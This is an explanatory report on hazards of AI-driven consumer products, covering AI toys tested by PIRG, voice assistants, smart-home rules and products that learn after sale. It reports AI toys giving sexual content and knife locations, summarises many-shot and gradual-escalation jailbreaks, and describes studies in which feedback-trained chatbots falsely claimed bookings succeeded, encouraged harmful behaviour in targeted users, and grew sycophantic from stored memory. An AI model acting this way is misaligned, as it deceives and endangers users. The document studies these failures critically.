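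A product's name can also undermine its warnings. NHTSA observed that Tesla's name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, while rival makers favoured words such as "assist" and "team". In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that the name was misleading and broke state law. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla then stopped using the name in its marketing in the state, and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving.

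The ruling was about advertising, so the department did not have to show that the name had caused a crash. The name's effect on drivers' attention is hard to separate from the effect of the car's design. The driver in San Antonio had stopped watching the road even though the system he was using had a fairly modest name.

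## Toys and assistants that talk

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl in the United States asked Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, for a challenge. She and her mother had been copying exercises from a video, and she wanted another. The speaker answered with a challenge from the web, which was to push a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs. This can cause a shock or a fire. Her mother was in the room and shouted at the speaker to stop. BBC News reported that Amazon corrected the error after learning of it.

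The speaker correctly recognised the request and found text that did describe a challenge. The text apparently came from a news article warning parents about a dangerous craze, but the software picked out the description without the warning. Nobody can expect a ten-year-old to supervise a speaker, whereas carmakers can at least argue that a driver is an adult who has agreed to supervise the car.

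In 2021 the speaker read out words that a person had written. Many newer toys and assistants use a language model to compose each reply.

### From microphone to voice

A talking toy contains a microphone, a loudspeaker and an internet connection, and most of the processing happens on remote servers. Errors can occur at every step between the child's question and the toy's reply. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has tested toys for 40 years, examined several talking toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025).

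**Recording.** Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy, records only while someone holds down a button in its paw. Miko 3, a small robot with wheels and a screen, starts recording at the words "Hey Miko" and stops 10 seconds after the person finishes speaking. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the chatbot of that name, records whenever it is on, and it interrupted researchers several times while they were talking to each other.

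Speech recognition software turns the recording into text. The Miko 3 robot sometimes transcribed its own name as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for people aged 17 and over. "Hey Miko, dance" then became a question about the game. The later steps worked normally on this wrong text, and the robot explained how players taunt each other. This happened to more than one researcher, even with the user's age set to 5.

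**The language model and its instructions.** The model receives the new text, usually with some of the earlier conversation and a set of instructions from the toy company. The instructions might read, "You are a friendly bear talking to a five-year-old. Do not discuss weapons." These instructions influence the probability of each word in the reply, but the software does not enforce them as rules. As with other language models, the answers varied when researchers repeated a question.

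A second program, called a filter, may check the child's question, the model's reply or both. Many filters are learned components, so they too can miss a dangerous reply or block a harmless one. Simpler filters look for listed words, as in Miko's app, which lets parents block up to 15 words or phrases. But a filter can recognize the danger in a sentence about plastic bags in a kitchen drawer only if it takes into account that a three-year-old asked for them.

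If speech software starts reading a reply aloud before the filter has checked all of it, a child may hear something dangerous before the filter can block it. The order of information in a complete reply also matters. When a researcher asked Kumma where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and only then advised asking an adult.

Mattel's Hello Barbie (2015) could also hold a conversation, but its software chose from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so an editor could read every line before the doll went on sale. Nobody can review all of a language model's replies in advance, because it can compose a new reply to any question.

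The toy company may not control the model either. Kumma ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a supplier can replace such a model without changing anything in the bear. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets toy companies build on its models if they keep minors safe. It gives those companies some tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether the companies have to use them.

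### The PIRG tests

For the 2025 tests, the researchers bought four toys and asked them about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also raised sex, drugs and violence, both in brief exchanges and in conversations of between 10 minutes and an hour. One toy, Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection for long enough to test. The other three gave these results:

| Toy | Dangerous objects | Mature topics, brief exchanges | Mature topics, longer conversations |
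|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, age set to 5 | Refused most questions but suggested a kitchen drawer for plastic bags | Usually changed the subject | Kept its limits |
| Miko 3, age set to 5 | Refused most questions but suggested places for plastic bags and matches | Usually referred the tester to an adult | Kept little from one question to the next, so long conversations did not develop |
| Kumma, no age setting | Suggested places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed sex in explicit detail |

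Kumma's owners can choose among several models. With one from the French company Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to strike a match, but added that matches were for grown-ups. The sexual conversations took place with GPT-4o. In one, a researcher talked about the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and then introduced a sexual topic. The bear explained it and asked which part sounded most fun. In longer conversations, it raised explicit subjects that the researcher had not mentioned.

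PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. Two of them gave sexually explicit answers and suggested where to find knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, also suggested where to find bleach, batteries and plastic bags. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

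Kumma had improved a great deal and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Curio's Grok still listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on, as did a robotic pet called the Ropet Kamomo. The Ropet also photographed a researcher unexpectedly, including with a setting turned on that should have prevented new photos.

When NBC News tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, the toy described historical atrocities in graphic detail with little coaxing, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026).

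These tests recorded the toys' answers but did not measure injuries. A child is injured this way only if the child asks, the toy gives a dangerous answer, and the child then finds the object and gets hurt with it. A child who eats in the kitchen every day learns little from hearing that knives are in a drawer. A list of ten places to look is more worrying, because a parent who has moved the knives out of reach may well have chosen one of them. Instructions for lighting a match are worse, because they teach a skill that many young children lack.

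### The limits of testing by adults

Adults asked all these questions, including some that few children would ask. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that a child would be unlikely to raise the sexual topic that triggered Kumma's responses, or to pursue it as they did.

Testing a toy only with adults can also make it look safer than it is. Young children mispronounce words, repeat the same question many times and may talk to a toy every day for months. Speech recognisers tend to make more errors with young children's voices than with adults', so a test with adult voices may miss some of the misunderstandings that occur when children use the toy.

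One recorded answer can prove that a toy gives dangerous information, but one refusal is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because the next reply may differ. If a toy gives an acceptable answer in all of 20 independent attempts, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 14 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts without a failure. Kumma's better result in 2026 therefore shows that the bear did better in the conversations PIRG tried, but it doesn't establish a failure rate.

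PIRG's results don't establish a failure rate for the market either. Child-safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in autumn 2026, and PIRG did not choose its seven at random. Two bad results out of seven could mean that such failures are common, or that the researchers chose toys that were more likely to fail.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Part of the problem is simple arithmetic. If each reply has a chance q of being unsuitable, the chance of at least one unsuitable reply among n is

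1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a toy or assistant gives a bad reply 1 time in 500, a chat of 10 replies has a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one. The chance rises to 33 per cent in a chat of 200 replies, even though the safeguards work equally well throughout.

If the safeguards also weaken and the rate rises to 1 in 100 for the second half of the long chat, the chance becomes 70 per cent. A tester has to compare failure rates for similar questions asked early and late to tell weakening from mere exposure. PIRG's published examples don't allow that comparison, but Kumma's behaviour in 2025 looks like real weakening, because the bear usually changed the subject in short exchanges and became more explicit as long ones went on.

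OpenAI acknowledged the effect in its own products in August 2025, when it faced a wrongful-death suit from the family of a 16-year-old boy. The company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges.

One likely cause is that the instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. If a toy company writes 200 words of instructions and a child and toy then exchange 9,000 words in an hour, the instructions make up only about 2 per cent of the text the model is working from. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues had chatbots with set instructions talk to each other and checked how well they kept to them. Two popular models, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers traced this partly to the models giving less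 weight to the opening instructions as the conversation went on.

Language models also continue the patterns in the text before them, so each unsuitable answer makes another more likely. Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) tested an extreme case by filling a model's input with invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions. Five such dialogues did not get the model to answer a harmful question itself, but 256 consistently did. A child's conversation with a toy would contain far fewer harmful exchanges, but the same tendency may help explain why Kumma kept giving unsuitable answers after the first.

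Gradual changes of subject are harder to catch than abrupt ones. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes an attack that starts with harmless questions and moves in small steps towards a forbidden subject, referring back to the model's own replies. An automated version outperformed other attacks on GPT-4 by 29 to 61 per cent. These attacks were deliberate, but a child who keeps asking "and then what?" may take the same small steps by accident. A filter that checks one reply at a time won't detect how far the conversation has moved.

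All three papers measured models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models resist many of these attacks better. Safeguards still failed in two of the toys tested in 2026, so the availability of better models does not guarantee that a particular toy has one.

The toys that did well show that a maker can limit the problem. In 2025, Miko 3 mostly treated each question as the start of a new conversation. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, the robot could not answer. This made the robot less engaging but left less room for a conversation to drift. Grok stayed within its limits despite having a longer memory. It would discuss the glory of dying in battle in Norse myth but changed the subject when a researcher asked about carrying weapons as a Norse warrior.

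### Attachment and distress

A toy that avoids dangerous subjects such as knives may still upset a child who wants to stop playing. Murray and colleagues tested this by saying goodbye to toys. In one exchange, Miko 3 displayed a frightened expression, put its hands to its face and rocked from side to side. When a researcher asked how it would feel if the user left, it replied that it would be "very sad". Grok sometimes suggested another game instead of ending the conversation.

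Miko 3 also responded to "I want to play with my friends" by starting a nursery-rhyme video. The maker may have designed this to keep children with the robot, or the software may have processed "play" as a request for a video. In either case, a child might stay to watch.

When users said goodbye, Kumma usually let them go with a friendly reminder that it would be there later, though it was the least safe of the three toys on sexual topics. A maker can therefore improve its filter without dealing with attachment. According to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), PIRG found in 2026 that Miko 3 protested less often at goodbyes than before and that parents could switch its chatbot off entirely.

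Children have always loved dolls, and many have imaginary friends, but they make up the other side of those friendships themselves. An AI toy declares its affection in words that a company has designed or at least allowed. The card in the Miko 3 robot's box began "Dear best buddy", and for each day of use the robot gave children "gems" that they could exchange for stickers.

Child-development specialists worry that such toys may displace human contact. *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), an advisory from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, warned families that companies design the toys to communicate like a trusted friend. Rachel Franz, a Fairplay programme director, spoke of "false trust and friendship" in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told a Senate committee that bots which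 interfere with young children's bonds with their caregivers have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences".

The "unknown" part of that judgement is better supported. The toys are too new for long-term studies, and the PIRG researchers recorded what the toys did, not how children developed. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested three AI toys and rated the overall risk of such toys "unacceptable", partly because of attachment, but this was an expert assessment of the products and did not measure harm.

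In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of an $800 children's robot called Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. Parents posted videos of children crying at the news. The videos show that some children had become attached to the robot, but not how many had or how long their distress lasted.

Chatbots may also help children. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. A teaching tool has no particular need to tell children that it loves them or is their best friend, so makers could remove such statements and keep much of this benefit.

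In a Common Sense Media poll of parents, more than half did not want AI toys or devices to act as friends or give emotional comfort, but nearly one in five did. Some 79 per cent were concerned about difficulties in setting limits on use. That concern was justified for the Miko robot, whose subscription included a daily time limit that covered only part of the phone app. When researchers set the limit to 30 minutes, the robot kept running. The app also reported only 19 minutes of use for a week in which they had used the robot for over an hour.

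### Makers, retailers and state bans

FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys after the 2025 tests. OpenAI also suspended the company's access to its models, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Kumma later returned to sale with better safeguards. Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later, PIRG judged any fixes Alilo had made "insufficient".

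Miko told Giella that its robot outperformed leading general-purpose models in the company's own child-safety tests, and that PIRG's 2026 report had named it the platform with the most consistent safeguards. The company's tests are weak evidence without their questions and failure rates, but PIRG's results suggest that Miko 3 was among the safer toys.

On 21 November, Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn toys that PIRG had criticised. Wingfield (2026), in *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns*, gives the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny as examples. On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling all AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. By early December, Amazon had removed most of those aimed at children, including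 toys from Miko and Curio, and said that brands now needed approval before selling them. eBay had not done the same. Walmart said it blocks AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements.

Amazon therefore removed some of the better toys along with the worst. Removing a whole category makes sense if there is no agreed test to tell them apart, but it gives makers less reason to improve their toys. Enforcement is also difficult. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, describes a plush rabbit that was back on Amazon under a different seller 48 hours after its removal. Amazon then removed it again.

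California will ban many of these toys from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031, unless legislators extend the ban. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) does not give the start date, which follows from the state's constitution. An ordinary law takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after its enactment, and the governor signed this one on 10 September 2026.

The law forbids anyone to make, sell, exchange, possess with intent to sell, or offer to a retailer a toy that includes a "companion chatbot". Families may keep toys they already own. The law defines a toy as any physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) set the limit at 18 and defined toys only by what the manufacturer had designed or intended. The word "marketed" matters because many Amazon listings promoted toys for three-year-olds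 but gave the age range as 16 to 18.

The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. This definition addresses the concern about attachment better than the concern about dangerous answers, such as those about knives, because a toy that answered any question but remembered nothing might fall outside it. A manufacturer could argue that its robot is exempt for this reason, but the argument would be harder to make if the company advertised the robot as a best friend.

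According to a California Assembly analysis, a person injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, legal costs, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that the version of the bill covering under-18s could also ban tutoring tools with playful designs. Legislators lowered the age limit, but the objection still applies to tools for younger pupils. The foundation also argued that a temporary ban only postpones the decision about how to regulate the toys. Supporters want the delay to give the state time to write standards, so its value will depend on whether those standards are written by 2031.

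New York's governor signed a similar law on 24 November 2026. It imposes a five-year ban on certain AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, starting on 22 February 2027.

### Assistants that operate appliances

California exempts a stand-alone speaker that takes voice commands if it does not sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. An ordinary smart speaker would usually qualify, but it may be able to do more physical harm than a teddy bear because it can switch on a heater or an oven.

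Speech recognition errors matter more when the output is an action. "Turn the heater off" differs from "turn the heater on" by one short word, which the noise of a running tap can hide. If a recogniser confuses the two once in 1,000 commands and a household gives the command twice a day, the error will happen about once every 16 months. The owner will usually notice, unless they gave the command just as they left the house. An assistant can reduce the danger by repeating the command aloud and asking for confirmation before it turns on anything that heats. If it also asked before turning on every lamp, people would soon get used to saying yes without listening.

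A voice assistant may respond to speech that doesn't come from anyone in the room. In January 2017 a television presenter in San Diego discussed a child who had ordered a doll's house through an Echo, and repeated the words of the order. Viewers complained that their own speakers had then tried to order one.

Speakers also react to words that resemble the wake word. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television programmes to popular smart speakers twice and observed up to 0.95 false activations an hour. At that rate, a home with the television on for four hours a day would have about 1,400 a year.

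Hardly any of these would turn on an appliance, because the words that follow also have to resemble a valid command. If 1 in 100,000 did, a single household would have one such event about every 70 years, but a million households would have about 14,000 a year.

A remotely controlled oven can turn on by accident even without a speech recognition error. The Verge reported in August 2019 that several June smart ovens had switched on in the middle of the night and heated to 400 °F (about 200 °C) or more. The company's chief executive blamed owners for accidentally starting them through the app and promised an update to let people disable remote preheating. Accidental taps on a phone and commands from a television are both foreseeable misuse.

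### Automation rules that conflict

Many assistants also let owners create rules, such as "turn on the porch light at sunset". The newest can write a rule from a spoken request. Two rules that are sensible on their own can create a hazard together, even if the software follows both correctly.

Suppose a family has a 1,500-watt portable heater on a smart plug and a motorised bedroom window. One rule turns the heater on when the room falls below 18 °C and off when it reaches 20 °C. A second rule keeps the window open from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. for fresh air.

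If the heater stays on, the room warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it:

highest room temperature = outdoor temperature + heater power ÷ heat lost per degree

Suppose the room loses 60 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside when the window is closed, and 150 watts when it is open. The heater can then raise the room 25 degrees above the outdoor temperature with the window closed, but only 10 degrees with it open.

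| Night | Window | Highest temperature | What the heater does |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, 12 °C outside | Open | 22 °C | Switches off at 20 °C |
| January, 0 °C outside | Closed | 25 °C | Switches off at 20 °C |
| January, 0 °C outside | Open | 10 °C | Runs all night |

The heating rule is harmless in January if the window stays shut, and opening the window without the heater on only makes the room cold. Together, the two rules leave a portable heater running for up to eight hours while everyone sleeps, and if there is a curtain nearby, the wind could blow it against the heater. The family may have tried both rules in October and found that they worked. Many heater manuals forbid timers and remote switches, but the heater can still be connected to a smart plug.

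Software that looks for contradictory commands to one device will not find this conflict, because the rules control different devices and affect each other only through the air temperature. In *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (2018), Ding and Hu examined 185 official apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home-automation system. They found 162 hidden chains of interaction through the physical surroundings and judged 37 of the chains highly risky. In *Soteria* (2018), Celik, McDaniel and Tan checked 65 SmartThings apps against a list of safety and security requirements. Nine apps broke at least one requirement when run alone, and eleven more violations occurred only when apps ran together.

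Both studies analysed possible combinations, but neither counted how many homes had them. The number of combinations grows quickly as rules are added, and a home with 30 rules has 435 pairs. The makers of the heater, the plug and the window have probably never tested their products together. A plug that switches any heater off after an hour would remove most of this danger without needing data from the window, but the room would be cold by morning.

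## Products that learn from their users after sale

Post-sale adaptation is a change in a product's behaviour after purchase, driven by data from its use. Unlike a heater or window that follows fixed rules until somebody edits them, a learning thermostat changes its own schedule, so the settings a family tried in October may be different by January. Adaptation can happen in four ways: the product adjusts its own settings, its maker trains a new model on data from many customers, the maker trains on customers' ratings, or an assistant stores notes about its user that affect later answers.

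### Settings fitted on the device

Face ID converts each view of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists stored on the phone. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways the stored lists change. After a successful match, the phone may use the new list for a limited number of further matches and then discard it. After a failed match, the phone adds the new list only if the face came close to matching and the owner enters the passcode immediately. The neural network that computes the lists stays the same.

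These data never leave the phone, which protects the owner's privacy but also prevents Apple from checking what a particular phone has learned. The owner cannot read the lists either, but can delete them with a reset.

Owners of the Nest Learning Thermostat can more easily check how it changes. It learns from the temperatures they set, and can use its motion sensor or the location of their phone to add energy-saving periods. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, owners can let it change the schedule automatically and notify them of each change, or have it only suggest changes. They can also erase the preferences it has learned.

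A 2021 study by British consultants for the Office for Product Safety and Standards found that it is unclear how many household products learn from their users after sale.

### A smoke alarm that learns from dismissals

A robot mower that raises its threshold whenever its owner overrides a false alarm gradually misses more people. Suppose a smoke alarm with a learned detector adapts in the same way. It starts with a threshold of 0.50, and each dismissed warning raises it slightly:

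threshold = 0.50 + 0.02 × number of dismissals

After 15 dismissals, all for frying and burnt toast, the alarm's threshold is 0.80, so it stays silent when a real fire scores 0.75. It would have sounded for the same fire when the alarm was new and through the first 12 dismissals.

The alarm has learned from unrepresentative behaviour. Its owner cooks every day and has never had a fire, so every dismissal raises the threshold. A dismissal is also weak evidence that there was no danger, because a child or a half-asleep adult may press the button just to stop the noise.

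The product also shapes the data it learns from, which creates a feedback loop. Once the threshold has reached 0.70, an event that scores 0.65 produces no warning, so the owner has no chance to report that it was a real fire. The threshold stops rising only when it is higher than any score the household's cooking produces, regardless of how high real fires score.

A robot vacuum could fall into a similar loop if it mistook a dark rug for the top of a staircase and marked the area as off limits. It would never drive there again, so it would never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

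### A model trained on pooled data

In the second route, the maker collects recordings, images or conversations from many customers and trains a new version of the model on a selection of them. It then installs this version on everyone's products or runs it on its own servers. One household's unusual habits influence this model less than they would a thermostat that learns from that household alone, but a mistake in training reaches every customer.

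This is normal practice for chatbots. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policy documents and related pages from six developers, and found that all six train on customers' conversations. Anthropic used to ask permission first, but announced in August 2025 that it would use conversations unless the customer opted out. It is less clear how common the practice is for household goods. The British consultants found that companies in some sectors mainly use AI to analyse data from customers' devices and improve their products, which need not mean retraining a model in products already sold.

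Customers cannot inspect the pooled data or the new parameters. Opting out keeps a customer's later conversations out of training, but it does not change a model already trained on earlier ones. Only the maker can undo that training, by returning everyone to an older version.

Training a model on recent data can also make it worse at whatever those data leave out, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the smoke-alarm company collects a million recordings, of which 10 are real fires, and trains on a random 50,000, there is a 60 per cent chance that the training set contains no fires. Training then adjusts the parameters to deal better with toasters and steam, without correcting changes that make the model worse at detecting fires. A common remedy is to add old fire recordings to every new training set.

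#### Safety loss after harmless training

Language models can lose some of their safety training in the same way when they are fine-tuned, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that after two small models, Llama-2 and Mistral, were fine-tuned on harmless collections of school maths problems, film reviews and computer code, attempts to get harmful answers from them succeeded more often. The success rate rose further when the training data also included some harmful examples.

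Some harmless fine-tuning data weaken a model's safety more than others. Examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken it most, according to research summarised in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations, and found that fine-tuning on them made the model less safe.

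*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews possible explanations for why further training on harmless text can weaken a model's safety training. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply and a small share of the parameters, so a little further training can disturb it. Filtering harmful text out of the training data would not prevent this, because the text that causes it is harmless.

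The two models in *Unforgotten Safety* date from 2023, and their training data did not come from a product on sale. Still, a toy company that fine-tunes a supplier's model on its own conversations would need to repeat the supplier's safety tests.

### Training on users' ratings

Many chatbots let people respond to an answer with a heart or a thumbs-up. A company can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers will get these reactions, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted scores. But a heart shows only that someone liked an answer at that moment, and people may like answers that are false or dangerous.

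Meta has tried this on its Meta AI chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update, trained partly on users' ratings, that had made the assistant too flattering. It is unclear how many other companies do this. As with pooled data, customers cannot inspect or reset the result.

#### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test. Users put a heart on only about 1 message in 1,000, often in emotional conversations or as a friendly way to end a chat. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on the prediction, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

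| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart, so the chatbot learned to say it more often. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. Per million replies, it received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and produced about 21,000 more goodbyes.

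The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom react to a refusal with a heart. This was a more serious problem than unwanted goodbyes, which do little harm. Filtering such examples out of the data hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. According to the paper's introduction, the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in its results.

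#### Targeting the users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users reward harmful answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, over several rounds on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models. The experiment had 128,000 opening prompts in 28 settings, which covered therapy-style chats, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

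In the booking chats, the booking tool failed and users could not see the error. They gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

In one version of the therapy chats, only 2 per cent of users gave good ratings to answers that encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it behaved properly with almost everyone else. It showed no difference from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Spot checks could miss the problem too, because a tester who played 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13 per cent chance of never playing a targeted user.

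The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples did not help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Such examples can help prevent forgetting, but here the ratings kept rewarding harmful answers. The second remedy, a separate model that filtered out harmful conversations before each round of training, often helped. In the booking chats, however, the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to catch.

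No real people took part, and the researchers designed the ratings so that harmful answers would earn approval. The number of real users who would reward dangerous advice is therefore unknown. But the 2 per cent result means that a company cannot assume its product will stay safe just because most of its customers are sensible.

### Stored memory

In the fourth route, the model's parameters stay the same. Software picks out details from a conversation, such as "the user is vegetarian", and saves them as notes. When the user starts a new conversation, the software adds some or all of the notes to the text the model receives. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have this kind of memory.

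OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected services such as Gmail among the possible sources of ChatGPT's memories. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a version of the memory feature that builds memories in the background, including details users never asked it to remember.

Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but the summary is incomplete. A list of sources may appear below a reply, but it may not include everything that influenced the reply. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and if someone turns memory off and later turns it back on, the product may create new memories from old chats.

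#### Notes that preserve mistakes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether memory makes it worse. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or a moral question, then asked models a related question with a known answer. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without the history switched to the user's wrong answer.

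GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7 per cent of the moral questions when it received the whole conversation, and on 41.2 per cent when it received only the notes from Mem0, a widely used memory system. The rate rose less on science and medicine questions, from 1.1 to 3.5 per cent.

The researchers mainly blame how the software saves notes. Mem0 saved little more than one short note per moral conversation, and the note tended to keep the user's opinion and omit the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7 per cent) or argued back (42.1 per cent). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate dropped to 6.9 per cent. However, users who change their minds after a conversation ends may never tell the assistant.

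*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead of the artificial ones in that experiment. Thirty-eight US students used a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without information from each student's chats. They had adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so they counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

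| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Here too, a condensed profile had more effect than the conversation it came from. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, and Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the full conversation but not with the profile.

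*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test and found the highest failure rates. It gave 18 models sets of stored memories, each followed by a question. In 200 cases, a model could fail by deferring to the user's beliefs, and the median failure rate was about 97 per cent. In another 200, a model could fail by letting a memory from one part of the user's life distort an answer about another, and the median failure rate was 53 per cent.

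Those rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. A model that fails 26 per cent of independent attempts will fail at least once in three attempts about 59 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, the best performer, scored 59 per cent on the sycophancy cases. The same model did badly with Mem0's notes in the experiment by Bensal and colleagues, so a good result with one memory system may not carry over to another.

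When an assistant carries out tasks, a user's mistaken belief can affect its actions as well as its answers. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether such agents ignore or update a stored memory when they should. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that save a user's claim in lasting memory, where it can influence later tasks.

### Evidence of harm in actual use

Among these studies, only Meta's test measured how a product changed for its real users, and it tracked heart reactions and the product's wording, not injuries. The British consultants found little physical harm, but that was in 2021, before assistants with long memories were on the market.

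Jain and colleagues cite two press reports about ChatGPT. In one, a user became convinced, over 300 hours of conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. In the other, the chatbot told a psychiatric patient that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. Both are serious failures, but it is unclear from the reports how much was due to accumulated context and how much to the model's general tendency to agree.

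### The case for adaptation

A product that never adapts can also be dangerous, especially for people its maker did not have in mind. Apple's Sound Recognition alerts the owner to sounds such as sirens and crying babies. Apple designed it for people who are hard of hearing, according to MacRumors' *How to Use the Sound Recognition Accessibility Feature in iOS 14*. A standard model may not recognise an unusual alarm, but Cult of Mac reports that the owner can teach the phone the sound by playing it five times in a quiet house.

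An iPad that has learned the sound of an alarm from five recordings without background noise may not recognize it when the television is on. Apple's *Recognize sounds using iPad* says not to rely on the feature where someone could be injured. As an extra warning, though, it may help someone who would not otherwise hear the alarm.

The British consultants note that people with speech impairments have had trouble with voice assistants. An assistant that adapted to one person's voice might understand that person better. Accurate memories also help. A note that a child is allergic to nuts could stop an assistant from suggesting a dangerous recipe. Bensal and colleagues found that when the user's belief was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, stored notes led the model to the right answer on 72 to 87 per cent of moral questions and about 40 per cent of scientific ones.

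### Bounds on learning

A maker can keep some of these benefits by limiting how much learning can change the product. Suppose the smoke alarm can raise its threshold no higher than 0.60. It reaches the limit after five dismissals, and it still sounds for the fire that scores 0.75. If the household's cooking produces scores spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.80, the owner gets a third fewer false alarms. Without the limit, the alarm would eventually stop sounding for cooking, but it would also miss that fire.

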